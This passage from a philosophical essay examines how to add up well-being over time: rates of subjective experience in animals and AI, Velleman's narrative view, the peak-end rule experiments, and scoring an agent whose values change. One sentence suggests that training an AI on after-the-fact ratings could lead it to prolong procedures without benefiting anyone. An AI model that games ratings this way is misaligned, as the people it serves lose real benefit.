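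His evolutionary argument for a connection applies to some animals much better than to others. A ground squirrel that spots a predator has to decide whether to run and which alarm call to give, so more subjective time to think would help it survive. A tsetse fly has similarly sharp vision, but its reactions are probably mostly fixed, so it could benefit from faster reflexes without any more conscious experience per second.

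Even a perfect correlation between flicker-fusion frequency and the rate of experience wouldn't show how much the rate differs between animals. An animal with twice the flicker-fusion frequency might have 1.2 times the rate of experience, or five times. The calculation for the flycatcher and the turtle assumes the two are proportional, an assumption Rethink Priorities warns against.

Mogensen's own credence is lower, at 10 to 30 per cent, though he says that his view isn't very stable. He is no more doubtful than Schukraft that animals differ in their rates, but he doubts that the difference matters morally. For animals, this makes it reasonable to leave $r$ out as a first approximation, since the multipliers are small. Leaving it out is harder to justify for very fast minds. Suppose someone gives a 20 per cent chance to the view that subjective time counts, and weights the totals by their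 probabilities. The ten-minute pain of the mind that runs 100 times as fast then comes to 0.2 × (−5,000) + 0.8 × (−50) = −1,040, which is still about twenty times the clock figure. Averaging over moral views in this way is controversial, but if we do it, subjective time can greatly change the total even for someone moderately sceptical that it counts.

### A unit for AI systems

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively suggest measuring the subjective duration of a digital mind's experience as clock time multiplied by the speed of computation. Running the same computation in half the time should produce the same experience, and running it twice should produce twice as much.

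For an emulation, this is enough to determine $r$, because we can compare it with the brain it copies. If the brain took ten minutes and the emulation takes six seconds, $r$ is 100. But most AI systems don't copy any particular brain. For them, the proposal only lets us compare two runs of the same program. In symbols, a program $P$ that runs at speed $s$ has

$$r=c_P\,s,$$

where $c_P$ is a constant that we don't know and that may differ from one program to another. We can say that a system at double speed has twice as much experience per hour as before, if it has any. We can't say how its hour compares with a person's, or with that of a differently designed system. Operations per second don't settle the matter, since a wasteful program may need ten times as many operations to do the same thing.

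To see how much depends on $c_P$, suppose that a language model is conscious, and that it writes a reply in ten seconds at $u=-5$ per minute. It produces the reply in 1,200 steps, one for each word or piece of a word. We could measure the duration in at least three ways:

| What we take as the measure | Duration | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The clock | 10 seconds | −0.8 |
| Each step as one frame of 450 milliseconds | 9 minutes | −45 |
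| The time a person would need to write the reply, say 20 minutes | 20 minutes | −100 |

The highest total is 120 times the lowest, and none of the three measures is well justified. We have no reason to think that a step in a language model corresponds to a frame of human vision. Comparing the model with a human writer is just as arbitrary, because we could instead compare it with a human reader, who would need only a few minutes for the same reply. The experienced utilities that Ren and colleagues estimated for AI models have a zero point, but turning them into totals would require a similarly arbitrary choice of how to measure duration.

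Clock time can also be measured in more than one way. Someone may send the model twenty messages over three days, with the model computing for only ten seconds each time. The whole conversation lasts three days, but if nothing runs between the replies, only 200 seconds of it could contain any experience.

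## Order, memory and the sum of moments

Whether we measure duration by a clock or by a mind's own pace, the order of the moments makes no difference to the integral. Dorsey quotes an example from the philosopher Larry Temkin. A person lives for a hundred years, and her well-being is at 10 for the first twenty years, then at 30, 50, 70 and 90 for twenty years each. Another person has the same levels in the opposite order. Both lives come to

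$$20\times(10+30+50+70+90)=5{,}000 .$$

If the falling life ended at 12 instead of 10, its total would be 5,040. Anyone who compares lives by their totals would then have to call it better, though many people would still choose the rising life.

Some philosophers, such as Joshua Glasgow, explain this by saying that a fall in well-being is bad in itself. Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, argues instead that later events change what earlier events mean, so a life's value isn't the sum of the values of its moments.

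### How later events change earlier ones

Velleman starts with two lives like those Temkin describes. One goes from a deprived childhood through years of struggle to success and a peaceful retirement, and the other goes from a blissful childhood to a miserable old age. He thinks most people would call the improving life better, even if each moment of one life could be paired with an equally good moment of the other. For his argument, he needs to claim only that this judgment is reasonable, not that it is correct, because anyone who adds up moments has to reject it from the start.

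He also points out that if values add up, a happy childhood adds a fixed amount to a life's total well-being, whatever happens later, and a miserable one permanently lowers the best total the person can still reach. Yet nobody who reads the first few chapters of a biography thinks that its subject is already "fifteen years to the good".

This argument is weaker than it looks. Suppose a life lasts 80 years and its level can lie anywhere between −10 and +10. After fifteen years at +5, the total can still be anywhere from −575 to 725, compared with −725 to 575 after fifteen years at −5. The difference between the two childhoods moves both limits by 150 units, but the range is 1,300 units wide, so someone who adds up moments can also say that nearly everything is still open.

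One could explain the preference for the rising life by giving later years more weight. The philosopher Michael Slote applied this explanation to two politicians. One gains power late, after years without it, and dies in office. The other has the same success in his youth, then loses power and never regains it. Velleman replies that a politician offered ten good years, and told nothing else, probably wouldn't much care whether they came in his thirties or his fifties. He would care, Velleman says, if he also learned that the early success would lead to a sudden decline and the late one would complete a long rise.

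A life's value may depend on more than how well off the person is at each moment. Suppose someone's years of political struggle end either in an election victory or in a lottery win and early retirement, and that the person is equally well off at every moment either way. Velleman thinks the victory contributes more to the life, because it makes the struggle a good investment, whereas the lottery win makes it superfluous. If he is right, two lives can have the same well-being $u(t)$ at every moment and still differ in value. Then no formula that takes only $u(t)$ as its input can be correct, even one that gives later years extra weight or penalizes falls in well-being.

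Velleman makes the same point about learning from misfortune. Suppose a tragedy takes 20 units of value from someone's life and she then learns something worth 5. If values simply add up, the total is −15 whether she learned it from the tragedy or from an encyclopedia. Yet most of us think she would be missing something if she chose to learn from the encyclopedia instead. The tragedy's usefulness can't be an additional good, because a means has no value on top of the end it leads to. If it did, we should pursue every goal by the longest possible route. Velleman concludes that the lesson changes what the tragedy means in her life, so that she has redeemed it instead of merely offsetting it.

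Velleman then considers a woman whose ten bad years of marriage end either in divorce and a happy second marriage or in happiness with the same partner. He prefers the life in which the first marriage works out, even if she is equally well off from day to day in both. To rule out the possibility that this life is better only because it fulfils more of her desires, he supposes that throughout the bad years she also wanted, just as strongly, to start afresh with someone else. Each ending then fulfils one desire and frustrates the other, but he still prefers the one in which her efforts succeed.

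For Velleman, the happy ending changes how much the bad years contribute to the value of her life. It doesn't change her well-being in those years, which is a fact about the past. On his view, a person has an interest in doing well at each moment and a separate interest in having a good life. Some turns in a life may be so bad that no amount of momentary well-being makes up for them.

He says the moments don't add up because we judge how well someone is doing at a moment by looking only at that moment. Similarly, two people with a million pounds each are equally rich, but the money does less for the one who is too ill to spend it, so we can't find out how well off they are by adding separate scores for wealth and health. Adding scores for separate moments likewise leaves out how the value of one moment depends on another. Kahneman and colleagues include interactions between moments in instant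 utility, but only where one moment changes how another feels. The victory and the lottery win need not differ in that respect.

Velleman's explanation has an odd consequence for animals. He assumes that a cow can't think of itself as lasting through time, so it can't care about which sequence of moments it gets. He concludes that its good and bad moments don't add up to anything, not even zero, and that death doesn't harm it. By the same reasoning, ten hours of pain would be no worse for a cow than ten minutes, which is very hard to accept. (Velleman allows that if a human being spent an entire life in a state of semiconsciousness, that life would be worth the sum of its moments. Such a person presumably can't think about sequences either, so it is unclear why the cow's moments don't add up too.)

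### Which assumption is in dispute

Take a life with $T$ periods and levels $u_1,\dots,u_T$. Leaving aside questions about the scale, someone who values the life by the sum of its levels makes four assumptions:

1. Its value depends only on the levels, so $V=f(u_1,\dots,u_T)$.
2. Raising the level in one period, with the others fixed, makes the life better.
3. The ranking of two lives never depends on the periods in which their levels are the same.
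4. Every period counts equally.

Slote can accept the first three and reject the fourth, since extra weight for later years is compatible with adding.

Someone who thinks that falls are bad in themselves can accept the first two and reject the third. Suppose we subtract half a point from the sum for each point the level drops from one period to the next. A person with two periods left to live can have either 50 and 50, or 30 and 75. If her level has been 30 so far, the second option is better, by 105 to 100. If it has been 50, the drop to 30 takes off 10 points, and the first option is better, by 100 to 95. So the ranking of her options depends on her past, even though that past is the same in both. A higher level in any one period still raises the total, because each extra point adds a full point to the sum and increases the deduction for a later fall by at most half a point.

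Velleman rejects the first assumption, which the other two views share.

The word "separability" can hide these differences. Broome, in *The value of living longer*, defines separability of times for a whole population. Let $g_t$ be the list of everyone's levels of well-being at time $t$, including who is alive. Times are separable if the overall value has the form

$$G=\tilde v\big(v_1(g_1),\,v_2(g_2),\dots,v_T(g_T)\big),$$

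where $\tilde v$ rises with each of its inputs. We can then value a snapshot of the population at each moment, and the snapshot values settle the value of the whole. With only one person, each snapshot contains a single level, so the condition comes to little more than the first two assumptions on the list.

Broome objects that treating times as separable ignores how long people live. He compares two populations in which exactly two people are alive at any time, all at the same constant level of well-being. In one, people live twice as long. Every snapshot of one population is as good as the matching snapshot of the other, so anyone who thinks times are separable has to call the populations equally good. Broome thinks this is wrong, because a long life is better than two short ones that fill the same period. He calls people who accept the conclusion separatists. They see no loss if someone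 dies and a new person with the same well-being replaces her.

One could try to defend judging by snapshots by counting each person's lifespan as part of her well-being at every moment. Broome calls this strategy dispersion, and shows that it fails in a simple case. Two populations each have two people alive at any time. In the equal population, both have two-year lives. In the mixed population, one has a three-year life and the other a one-year life. The lifespans in every snapshot add up to four years in both populations. But twelve years of life make up six lives in the equal population and eight in the mixed one, where the average life is only a year and a half. The snapshots don't show this difference because longer-lived people appear in more of them.

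None of this shows that moments fail to add up within one person's life. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Broome concludes in *Weighing Lives* (2004) that they do add up, provided we set zero at the level where continuing to live is neither better nor worse for the person. So Broome rejects separability of times for populations but still adds up the moments within a single life, and Velleman's examples challenge that use of addition.

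### Can we keep the sum?

Perhaps we prefer the rising life because we don't really believe that the two lives' moments are equally good. We may assume that joys and miseries are more intense in maturity than in childhood. Velleman doubts this, because if asked why we prefer the rising life, we would probably just say that a life that gets better is better than one that gets worse. That answer is weak evidence, since people often don't know why they prefer something.

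The direction of a life also affects how people feel, because they lament what they have lost. Dorsey tries to exclude such effects by comparing O. J. Simpson, who went from stardom in sport and film to disgrace and prison, with an invented J. O. Nospmis, who goes from prison to a celebrated career as a coach. Even if Simpson never thinks about his former success and minds only being in jail now, Dorsey thinks the downfall matters to how good his life is. A more recent work, also called *Well-Being and Time*, defends the opposite view, that we should add the good in a life and subtract the bad, and that the story matters only when it affects our experience. On this view, if Simpson has really stopped minding his downfall, it makes no further difference. Neither side can support its position here with much more than its judgment about the case.

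Another way to keep the sum is to change the numbers in it. If the lesson redeems the tragedy, perhaps the tragic year was never as bad as −20. Some philosophers think that later events can affect how well off a person was earlier, for example when death frustrates the desires she had in her last years. This doesn't require backward causation, just as Friday's weather can make Monday's forecast wrong without changing anything that happened on Monday. Velleman objects that this view gives the wrong answers about how well off people are at particular moments. If a woman died at the height of an ambitious career, it would imply that she had been doing worse and worse towards the end, because she kept acquiring ambitions that she would never fulfil.

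Broome's warning about dispersion also applies here. Suppose we think the levels in Temkin's rising life, which add up to 250, make a life worth 270. We can add 4 to each of the five levels to bring the total to 270. But we needed the 270 to find the 4, so we learn nothing from the sum. To avoid this, we need an independent account of how good each moment is. *A new well-being atomism* (2022) defends such an account. On this account, a life's value depends solely on the value of its moments, but momentary value is broad enough to capture more of what critics think a simple sum misses. But if a moment's value includes more than how it feels, the total is no longer an integral of experienced utility.

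The preference for improvement may also be a mistake. Dorsey describes two weekends that help test this. On the lost weekend, someone has a great time watching football on Friday, drinks too much, feels terrible on Saturday and is only slightly better on Sunday. On the found weekend, the drinking happened on Thursday, so Friday is terrible, Saturday is slightly better and Sunday is great. If we give the days of the lost weekend levels of 8, −5 and −3, and those of the found weekend −5, −3 and 8, both weekends add up to 0. Dorsey sees very little difference in how good they are, although only the found weekend improves.

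Dorsey uses this case against people who give later goods more weight or think falls are bad in themselves. In his view, what matters is how the events of a life fit into long-term projects, and an upward slope is only a sign that those projects succeeded. So he thinks one can care about a life's shape and still hold that the timing of a good makes no difference in itself. Someone who defends the integral could draw a different lesson from the weekends. The preference for improvement fades when the period is short enough to imagine in full, so perhaps it comes from how we imagine long ones. Since nobody pictures eighty years moment by moment, we are more likely to picture the person looking back from the end, and to give the end too much weight.

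### What people remember of an episode

Psychologists have studied how people look back, though mostly over minutes and not lifetimes. Kahneman and colleagues call the result remembered utility, which is a person's own judgment, after an episode, of how good or bad it was overall. They find that the average of two moments predicts it well:

$$R=\tfrac12\,(u_{\text{peak}}+u_{\text{end}}).$$

In this formula, called the peak-end rule, $u_{\text{peak}}$ is the most intense moment, good or bad, and $u_{\text{end}}$ is the level near the end. The rule leaves out duration. Psychologists use the term "duration neglect" for people's tendency to ignore how long a remembered experience lasted.

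The rule did well in an early experiment by Fredrickson and Kahneman, who showed people sixteen short films without a plot. *When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman et al., 1993) describes the films as ranging from penguins at play to an amputation. Each film had a version of about 45 seconds and one of about two minutes. While watching, people moved a sliding knob to show how good or bad they felt, and afterwards they rated their overall pleasure or discomfort. The average of peak and end correlated with these ratings at .77 for pleasant films and .69 for unpleasant ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Once the researchers controlled for that average, the correlations between duration and the ratings were .06 and −.02.

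People might have thought the question about overall pleasure was about the strongest moment. So in a second experiment, the researchers asked people to help choose clips for a videotape that would cause its viewers as little unpleasantness as possible. A clip's length should clearly matter for that task, but it had no effect on how people ranked the clips.

The best-known experiment used cold water. Thirty-two people each held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. They did the same with the other hand, but kept it in for another 30 seconds while the experimenter secretly let the water warm to 15°C. Half of them did the longer trial first. The experimenter then told them that they would have to repeat one of the trials and let them choose which. Sixty-nine per cent chose the longer one, though no third trial took place. Among the 21 people whose pain clearly eased as the water warmed,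 from an average of 8.5 to 4.4 on a 14-point scale, 17 chose the longer trial. Among the 11 who noticed little change, only 5 did. In a repeat with 37 new people, who didn't have to report their pain along the way, 65 per cent chose the longer trial.

Kahneman and colleagues rule out several other explanations. Most people could say correctly which trial had lasted longer. They didn't want more pain, since they all pulled their hand out as soon as they could, and none of them described the last half minute as pleasant. Relief was stronger after the short trial. In a similar experiment with noise, people also preferred the longer trial, which added four seconds at 66 decibels to ten seconds of an unpleasant sound at 78 decibels.

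In a more realistic case, Redelmeier and Kahneman studied patients in Toronto who were having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. The procedures lasted 23 minutes on average but varied widely. Patients rated their pain every minute and then rated the total pain afterwards. The total rating correlated at .67 with the average of the peak pain and the pain at the end, but at only .03 with duration. When researchers asked the doctors whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic, their answers also had almost nothing to do with how long the procedure had taken.

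The researchers then tested the rule in a trial with 682 patients. For a random half, the doctor left the instrument in place for about a minute after finishing the examination. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it hurt less than the minutes before. Patients who had the longer procedure rated it better overall than the others rated theirs. Kahneman and colleagues call the improvement highly significant, though in a trial this large even a modest effect can be. The researchers hoped that a milder memory would make patients more willing to return for another examination.

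### How well the rule holds up

Kahneman and colleagues are cautious about how far their results extend. The episodes were short, the participants were passive, and no episode mixed pleasant and unpleasant moments.

The meta-analysis *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results from different studies. The average of an episode's peak and end correlated with people's later judgments at 0.581 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.487 to 0.661), and this held across the conditions examined. Duration had essentially no effect. The episode's trend, variability and beginning all had weaker effects than its peak and end.

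However, the ordinary average of all the moments predicted the judgments about as well as the peak and end did, so it is hard to say that people use the peak-end rule in particular. The cold-water result has the same ambiguity. If we assume that pain stayed at 8.5 for the first minute and then fell steadily to 4.4, the average for the long trial is about 7.8, so people who judged by the average would also have preferred it. The evidence that people neglect duration is therefore stronger than the evidence that they give special weight to the peak and the end.

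Duration can still seem to matter when it affects the peak or the end. In the film study, longer unpleasant clips got worse ratings, but only because discomfort tended to build up during them. Kahneman and colleagues suggest estimating the integral from memory by asking separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average. A patient who remembers twenty minutes of pain at an average of 4 then has a total of −80, whatever overall rating she gives.

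### Adding pain and changing the order

The examples below show where the rules give different results. A short procedure lasts four minutes. A prolonged one has the same four minutes, then three more in which the pain eases. The last row has the minutes of the prolonged procedure in reverse order. Pain counts as negative utility, and the last column subtracts an extra half point for each point that utility falls from one minute to the next.

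| Procedure | Pain in each minute | Integral | Average | Peak-end | Sum with a penalty for falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4, 6, 8, 8 | −26 | −6.5 | −8 | −28 |
| Prolonged | 4, 6, 8, 8, 5, 3, 1 | −35 | −5 | −4.5 | −37 |
| Prolonged, reversed | 1, 3, 5, 8, 8, 6, 4 | −35 | −5 | −6 | −38.5 |

The short procedure is better by 9 units according to the integral, while the prolonged one is better by 3.5 according to the peak-end rule. But the prolonged procedure contains every minute of the short one plus three more painful minutes, so it is hard to see how it could be better for the patient while it lasts. Kahneman and colleagues mention unpublished experiments in which almost everyone chose the short trial when they compared descriptions of a short and a long one. Most people followed the peak-end rule, however, when they judged a series of such descriptions one at a time.

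A doctor might still have a good reason to prolong the procedure. If the three extra minutes reduce the patient's utility by 9 units but a milder memory spares her 20 units of dread before the next appointment, prolonging the procedure increases the integral over the whole period. The procedure itself need not have been less bad. But a hospital that aims only for high ratings afterwards could prolong procedures without benefiting anyone, and training an AI on such ratings could have a similar effect.

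The last column shows that someone can care about order without accepting the peak-end rule. With a penalty for falls, the prolonged procedure is better than its reverse because the pain eases at the end, but the short procedure is still best. A penalty for falls alone can never make extra pain an improvement, whereas a bonus for rises can. If each point of recovery added 2 extra points, the last three minutes would add 14 points for recovery and subtract only 9 for pain, so the prolonged procedure would rank above the short one, as it does under the peak-end rule.

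The experiments give some support to the suspicion that our preference for improving lives is a bias. If we apply the peak-end rule to Temkin's lives, the rising one scores (90 + 90)/2 = 90 and the falling one (90 + 10)/2 = 50. Someone who judged lives as people judge colonoscopies would strongly prefer the rising one, without considering struggle or reward. But the rule can't explain why anyone would prefer the election victory to the lottery win, since the peaks and the ends are the same. That preference needs another explanation, and perhaps Velleman's is correct.

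Like the peak-end rule, Velleman's view can favour a longer period of suffering over a shorter one. He compares deciding when to die with deciding how to end a story, so a person may reasonably turn down a few more good weeks, or hold on through weeks that will be nothing but hard. But he requires a reason from the person's life for accepting the extra suffering. A dying woman might hold on in pain to make peace with her brother, whereas the people who chose the longer cold-water trial had no such reason to accept another thirty seconds of discomfort.

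## Which valuation counts when the agent's values change

When Bob stopped liking stamps on June 14, his score for adding one fell from +1 to −1, and his score for removing one rose from −1 to +1. Suppose he added 200 stamps while he liked them and has removed 50 since. His valuation at a given time is the function he uses to score events at that time, and each of his valuations gives a score for everything he did.

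| | 200 stamps added | 50 stamps removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old valuation | +200 | −50 | +150 |
| New valuation | −200 | +50 | −150 |

The total is +150 if we score every event by Bob's earliest valuation (the top row) and −150 if we use his latest (the bottom row). Giving the two valuations equal weight yields the average of these totals, 0. Concurrent valuation scores each event by the valuation Bob holds when it happens, so the total is +200 from the top row plus +50 from the bottom row, or +250.

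PlatypusNinja's first way of scoring Bob's stamps was the concurrent one. The second was to discard his earlier utility as "false utility", which leaves only the +50. This counts the stamps he added in spring as worth nothing to him, which is milder than using his latest valuation and counting them as 200 separate harms.

In symbols, let $v_s(e)$ be the score that the agent at time $s$ gives to event $e$, and let $t(e)$ be the time of the event. Then

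$$C=\sum_e v_{t(e)}(e),\qquad S_s=\sum_e v_s(e),\qquad W=\sum_s \alpha_s S_s .$$

$C$ is the concurrent total, $S_s$ is the total by the valuation of time $s$, and $W$ is a weighted average of such totals, with weights $\alpha_s$ that add up to 1. If old Bob gets weight $\alpha$ and new Bob gets the rest, then

$$W=150\,\alpha-150\,(1-\alpha)=300\,\alpha-150 .$$

No choice of $\alpha$ makes this equal the concurrent total of 250, because that would require giving old Bob all the weight for the stamps he added and none for the stamps he removed.

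### Scoring events by the values of the moment

Concurrent valuation works well when all that matters is whether someone will like a thing when it happens. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) gives the example of Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a white-knuckle theme park at the age of ninety if he pays an extra £50 now. He would love the trip today but probably won't at ninety, so there seems little point in paying.

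Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, defends a similar idea about whole lives. He describes someone who knows that if she marries she will prefer being single, and that if she stays single she will prefer being married. With numbers that Bykvist uses for a case of this type, her attitudes might be:

| | Attitude to the married life | Attitude to the single life |
|---|---|---|
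| If she marries | −2 | 0 |
| If she stays single | 8 | 6 |

Whichever life she chooses, she will envy the other. But if she were married, she would dislike her marriage (−2), and if she were single, she would like her single life (6). Bykvist thinks these are the values to compare, and that her feelings about a life she isn't leading are irrelevant to how good that life is for her.

To see why, suppose someone could lead either of two lives. She would detest both if she led the first (−20 for each) and love both if she led the second (+20 for each). Either way, she would be indifferent between them. Adding up her attitudes to each life also gives a tie, at 0. Yet the second life is surely better for her, since she would love it and the first would make her miserable. One could try subtracting something for regret when a person prefers the life she missed. Bykvist replies that if the regret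 is unpleasant, it already affects how she feels about her life as a whole.

Bykvist assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each life, so his argument doesn't apply to Bob, who changes his mind halfway through his. The philosopher Chris Heathwood fills this gap by requiring desire and satisfaction to coincide, so that getting what you want benefits you only if you still want it when you get it. Bob wanted each stamp when he added it and wanted to be rid of it when he removed it, so on this view every addition and removal benefited him.

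The rule works less well for convictions. The blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* describes someone with liberal views on immigration who expects to become illiberal over the next twenty years, and who can choose now which policy her country will have by then. If she judges the policies by the values she will hold when the chosen one takes effect, she should choose the illiberal one. Most people in her position would refuse, because they see their future opinion as a mistake rather than a change in taste.

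Concurrent valuation also rewards a well-timed change of mind. If Bob's tastes flipped every month, he could add 200 stamps one month, remove them the next, and score 400 each cycle, even though the album ends up as it started. How bad this is depends on what the scores measure. If they measure enjoyment, and he really enjoys both filling the album and emptying it, 400 is a fair count. It is much harder to say what he has gained if they measure only whether he got what he preferred.

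The blog post responds to such cases by using different rules for different kinds of value. It splits the utility of an outcome, as judged at the present time $t$, into three parts:

$$U_t=OU_t+\sum_i ESU_{t_i}+\sum_i MSU_{t_i},$$

where the sums run over all the moments $t_i$ from now on. $OU_t$ covers what the agent takes to be objectively good, such as a just immigration policy, and only her present valuation counts for that. $MSU$ covers momentary enjoyments, such as a day at a water park, which get a score only while they are happening. $ESU$ covers things like friendship, which people value even at times when they aren't experiencing them, so every present and future valuation counts.

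On this view, Bob's total depends on why he lost interest in stamps. If his tastes just changed, we should score his enjoyment concurrently. If he came to think that collecting was a shameful waste, and takes that to be a fact about collecting, his new valuation should apply to whatever he does next. That division seems sensible, but the formula has a technical problem, because the balance between friendship and justice depends on how finely we divide time. A friendship valued at 2 at every moment contributes 40 over twenty years if we count one moment a year and 480 if we count one a month, while the objective part counts once either way.

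### Looking back from the end

People often defend a big decision by saying they will be glad they made it. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use a related test for "nudges", which steer people's choices without forbidding anything. They consider a nudge legitimate if it makes people better off as judged by themselves. If people make this judgment after the nudge, the test uses their latest valuation.

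But the decision itself may cause the agent to be glad of it later. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2022) takes up this worry from a paper by the philosopher L. A. Paul and Sunstein. If a nudge leads people into an experience that changes their values, they may approve of the nudge afterwards only because it changed them.

In an example from Pettigrew's book, Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around the age of forty. If she waits three months, the risk will be gone. At present she much prefers to wait. But if she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she would not swap them for the healthy child she could have had, and she will be glad she didn't wait. This hardly shows that she should conceive now. If she waits, she will presumably be just as glad to have the other child,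 so she will approve of either choice when she judges it by her latest valuation.

It can also imply that someone's choice is wrong whatever she chooses. Cheragh is thinking of writing a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise and the book will fall short of them, so she will wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't, she will keep her present standards, know that the book would have met them, and wish she had written it.

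Bykvist objects in general to judging lives by the preferences a person actually ends up with, because this makes the value of a life depend on whether she leads it. To work out which choice was best, she would first have to predict her choice, which would leave her nothing to deliberate about.

Using Bob's latest valuation makes his total drop from +200 on the evening of June 13 to −200 the next morning, although no stamps were added or removed overnight. If he came to like stamps again on the last day of his life, the total for the same additions and removals would be +150.

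The case for the latest valuation is stronger if values are something like beliefs about what is objectively worthwhile. Bob may have learned something about stamps, and we don't usually average a corrected measurement with the faulty one it replaced. But the immigration example suggests that even someone who believes in objective values can doubt that the latest opinion is always the best.

### Past desires and the would-be poet

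Decision theorists usually evaluate options by the valuation the agent has when choosing. Schwarz says that in a series of choices, the preferences relevant to the first choice are those the agent has when making it. If Bob planned his whole year on January 1 and foresaw what would happen in June, he would use his old valuation for the whole year, and he might ask a friend to lock up the album on June 13. This rule is for making choices and doesn't settle how well Bob's year went for him.

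It can be reasonable for an agent to bind its later self. Fernando, another of Pettigrew's characters, can commit now to giving a tenth of his pension to effective charities. He knows that once he retires he will want to leave the money to his children. If he thinks charity matters whatever he may later feel, it makes sense for him to commit. Derek Parfit described a similar case, in which a young Russian nobleman expects to lose his ideals and wants to commit himself before he does.

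Once an agent's values have changed, the old valuation loses much of its appeal. Parfit imagines someone who for years wanted above all to be a poet but now has no wish to write poems. Most people would deny that he should write some anyway just because he wanted to for so long.

One explanation is that the desire has lapsed. Many desires are conditional on their own persistence. You may want curry tonight, but only if you still want it by then, so nothing goes wrong if you change your mind and have soup. But the desire of Parfit's poet to write poems wasn't conditional in this way. Bykvist adds that personal ideals are typically unconditional. You can want to be honest and healthy in ten years even if by then you have become dishonest and lazy.

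So the poet's old desire is still unfulfilled, and anyone who thinks fulfilled desires make a life go well has to explain why that doesn't matter now. The conference talk *Past Desires and Well-being* (Oxford Podcasts, 2013) draws the same distinction between conditional and unconditional desires and argues that fulfilling past desires adds nothing to a person's well-being. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it "strange" to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. He took such cases as a reason to doubt that changing desires can be summed at all.

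Bob's table shows the reason for the doubt. We got 250, 150, 0 and −150 from the same four numbers, and Bob's desires don't determine which sum to use. He could also have a desire about which sum to use, but it might change on June 14 like the others.

Pettigrew thinks Brandt goes too far in claiming that past desires never matter, since a single exception would refute that claim. He first considers a case from Parfit and James Griffin. Bill has been a proud atheist all his life, but on his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. If only his present and future desires count, he should call one, which many people find hard to accept. Brandt answered that Bill's new desire is not "ideal", so we can ignore it. But if we also ignore his past desires, no desires are left to count, and anything he does is fine.

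Pettigrew thinks Bill's values haven't changed. Bill is still an atheist at heart, and terror is tempting him to act against what he values, much as a box of chocolates tempts someone who cares about her health. Pettigrew compares him with Brenda, a lifelong atheist who finds God in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is fatally injured on the way home. It seems fine for her to call a priest, because her values really have changed. So before we give Bob a second valuation, we need to know that he has stopped valuing stamps and isn't just tired of them that week.

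Pettigrew makes an exception to Brandt's rule when a person benefits from sacrifices her past self made. In his example, Blandine spent her youth practising music instead of seeing friends, and studied hard so that she could support herself as a musician. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and now she wants to study physics. She owes her university place to the work her younger self did for the sake of music. So when friends invite her to join a band, Pettigrew thinks she may give some weight to what her younger self wanted. He compares her to Roshni, who is undecided about university and goes partly because her late grandmother gave up a great deal for her education.

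The obvious reply is that Roshni's grandmother never abandoned her wish, whereas Blandine did. Pettigrew answers that if a person is a group of successive selves, Blandine's earlier self, the musician, didn't change her mind either, but went out of existence with her values intact, as the grandmother did. That will convince only people who already think of persons this way. Someone who thinks there is just one Blandine can say that she made the sacrifices, receives the benefits, and is free to spend them on physics.

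### Giving each self some weight

Several of a person's valuations may each count to some degree. Bricker (1980) says in *Prudence* that we might call a life most prudent if the person always acted to best coordinate and satisfy his past, present and future desires. Pettigrew turns a similar idea into a formula by treating a person as a group whose members are her selves at different times.

Under this proposal, Bob should use his current beliefs when he chooses, because they already take account of what he knew before. But he should replace his current utilities with a weighted average of the utilities of all his selves. Beliefs are treated differently because they share a goal, which is accuracy. Members of a hiking club can't complain if one of them estimates the chance of rain as well as the evidence allows, but they can if he also picks the route by his own tastes alone.

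Pettigrew defends averaging with what he calls the principle of minimal mutilation, which says that a compromise shouldn't lie further from the members' views than necessary. Old Bob scores an added stamp +1 and new Bob scores it −1. A compromise of +3 would be needlessly far from both, since +1 is closer to each. Between −1 and +1, moving closer to one Bob means moving away from the other, so this argument gives no reason to prefer one average to another. Pettigrew proves a general version for scores on many outcomes, given a particular measure of distance.

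The weights are then all that matters for Bob's stamps. After June 14, removing one more stamp scores

$$-\alpha+(1-\alpha)=1-2\alpha,$$

so Bob should go on removing stamps if old Bob's weight is less than ½ and stop if it is more. At exactly ½, everything he could do with a stamp scores 0. The equal weighting, which sounds like the fairest of the rules, gives him no guidance about stamps whatever.

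We could weight each self by how long it lasts. If Bob collected for nine years and has one year left to live, then $\alpha=0.9$, each removal scores −0.8, and he should keep the album he dislikes. If he has thirty years left, $\alpha=9/39\approx0.23$, each removal scores about +0.54, and he should get rid of it. Neither answer is absurd, but it is odd that an illness that shortens his life could give him a reason to keep his stamps, when all that has changed is how many days he will spend disliking them.

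The post *Choosing for changing selves I* suggests we may give our present values somewhat more weight than those of our other selves. One could also follow Parfit and give more weight to the selves psychologically closest to us. Either approach would soften the result for Bob, but how much extra weight to give is a matter of judgment, and at weights near ½ a small adjustment changes what he should do.

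### Can a change of mind revise the past?

The answer depends on what makes a life go well. Suppose first that it is felt pleasure. We assumed earlier that Bob takes half an hour to mount each stamp and gets 2 units of pleasure an hour. His 200 stamps then gave him a hundred hours of mild pleasure, worth 200 units, and he had that pleasure whatever he thinks of it now. A commenter on *Total Utility is Illusionary* points out that a better telescope may change our estimate of how powerful a stellar explosion was a million years ago, but it can't change the explosion. Similarly, if Bob now says he never enjoyed stamps, his new judgment of that pleasure may be more or less accurate than his old one.

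On this view, the −150 is Bob's current judgement of his past, not a rival measurement of his utility. The total is 250 only if he gets 50 units of enjoyment from removing 50 stamps. If he spends five bad-tempered minutes throwing them out, the true figure may be nearer 200.

The commenter applies this to the painter who cared only about a final auction. If the painter comes to find the weeks of practice worthwhile, that adds nothing to the years already spent practising without enjoyment.

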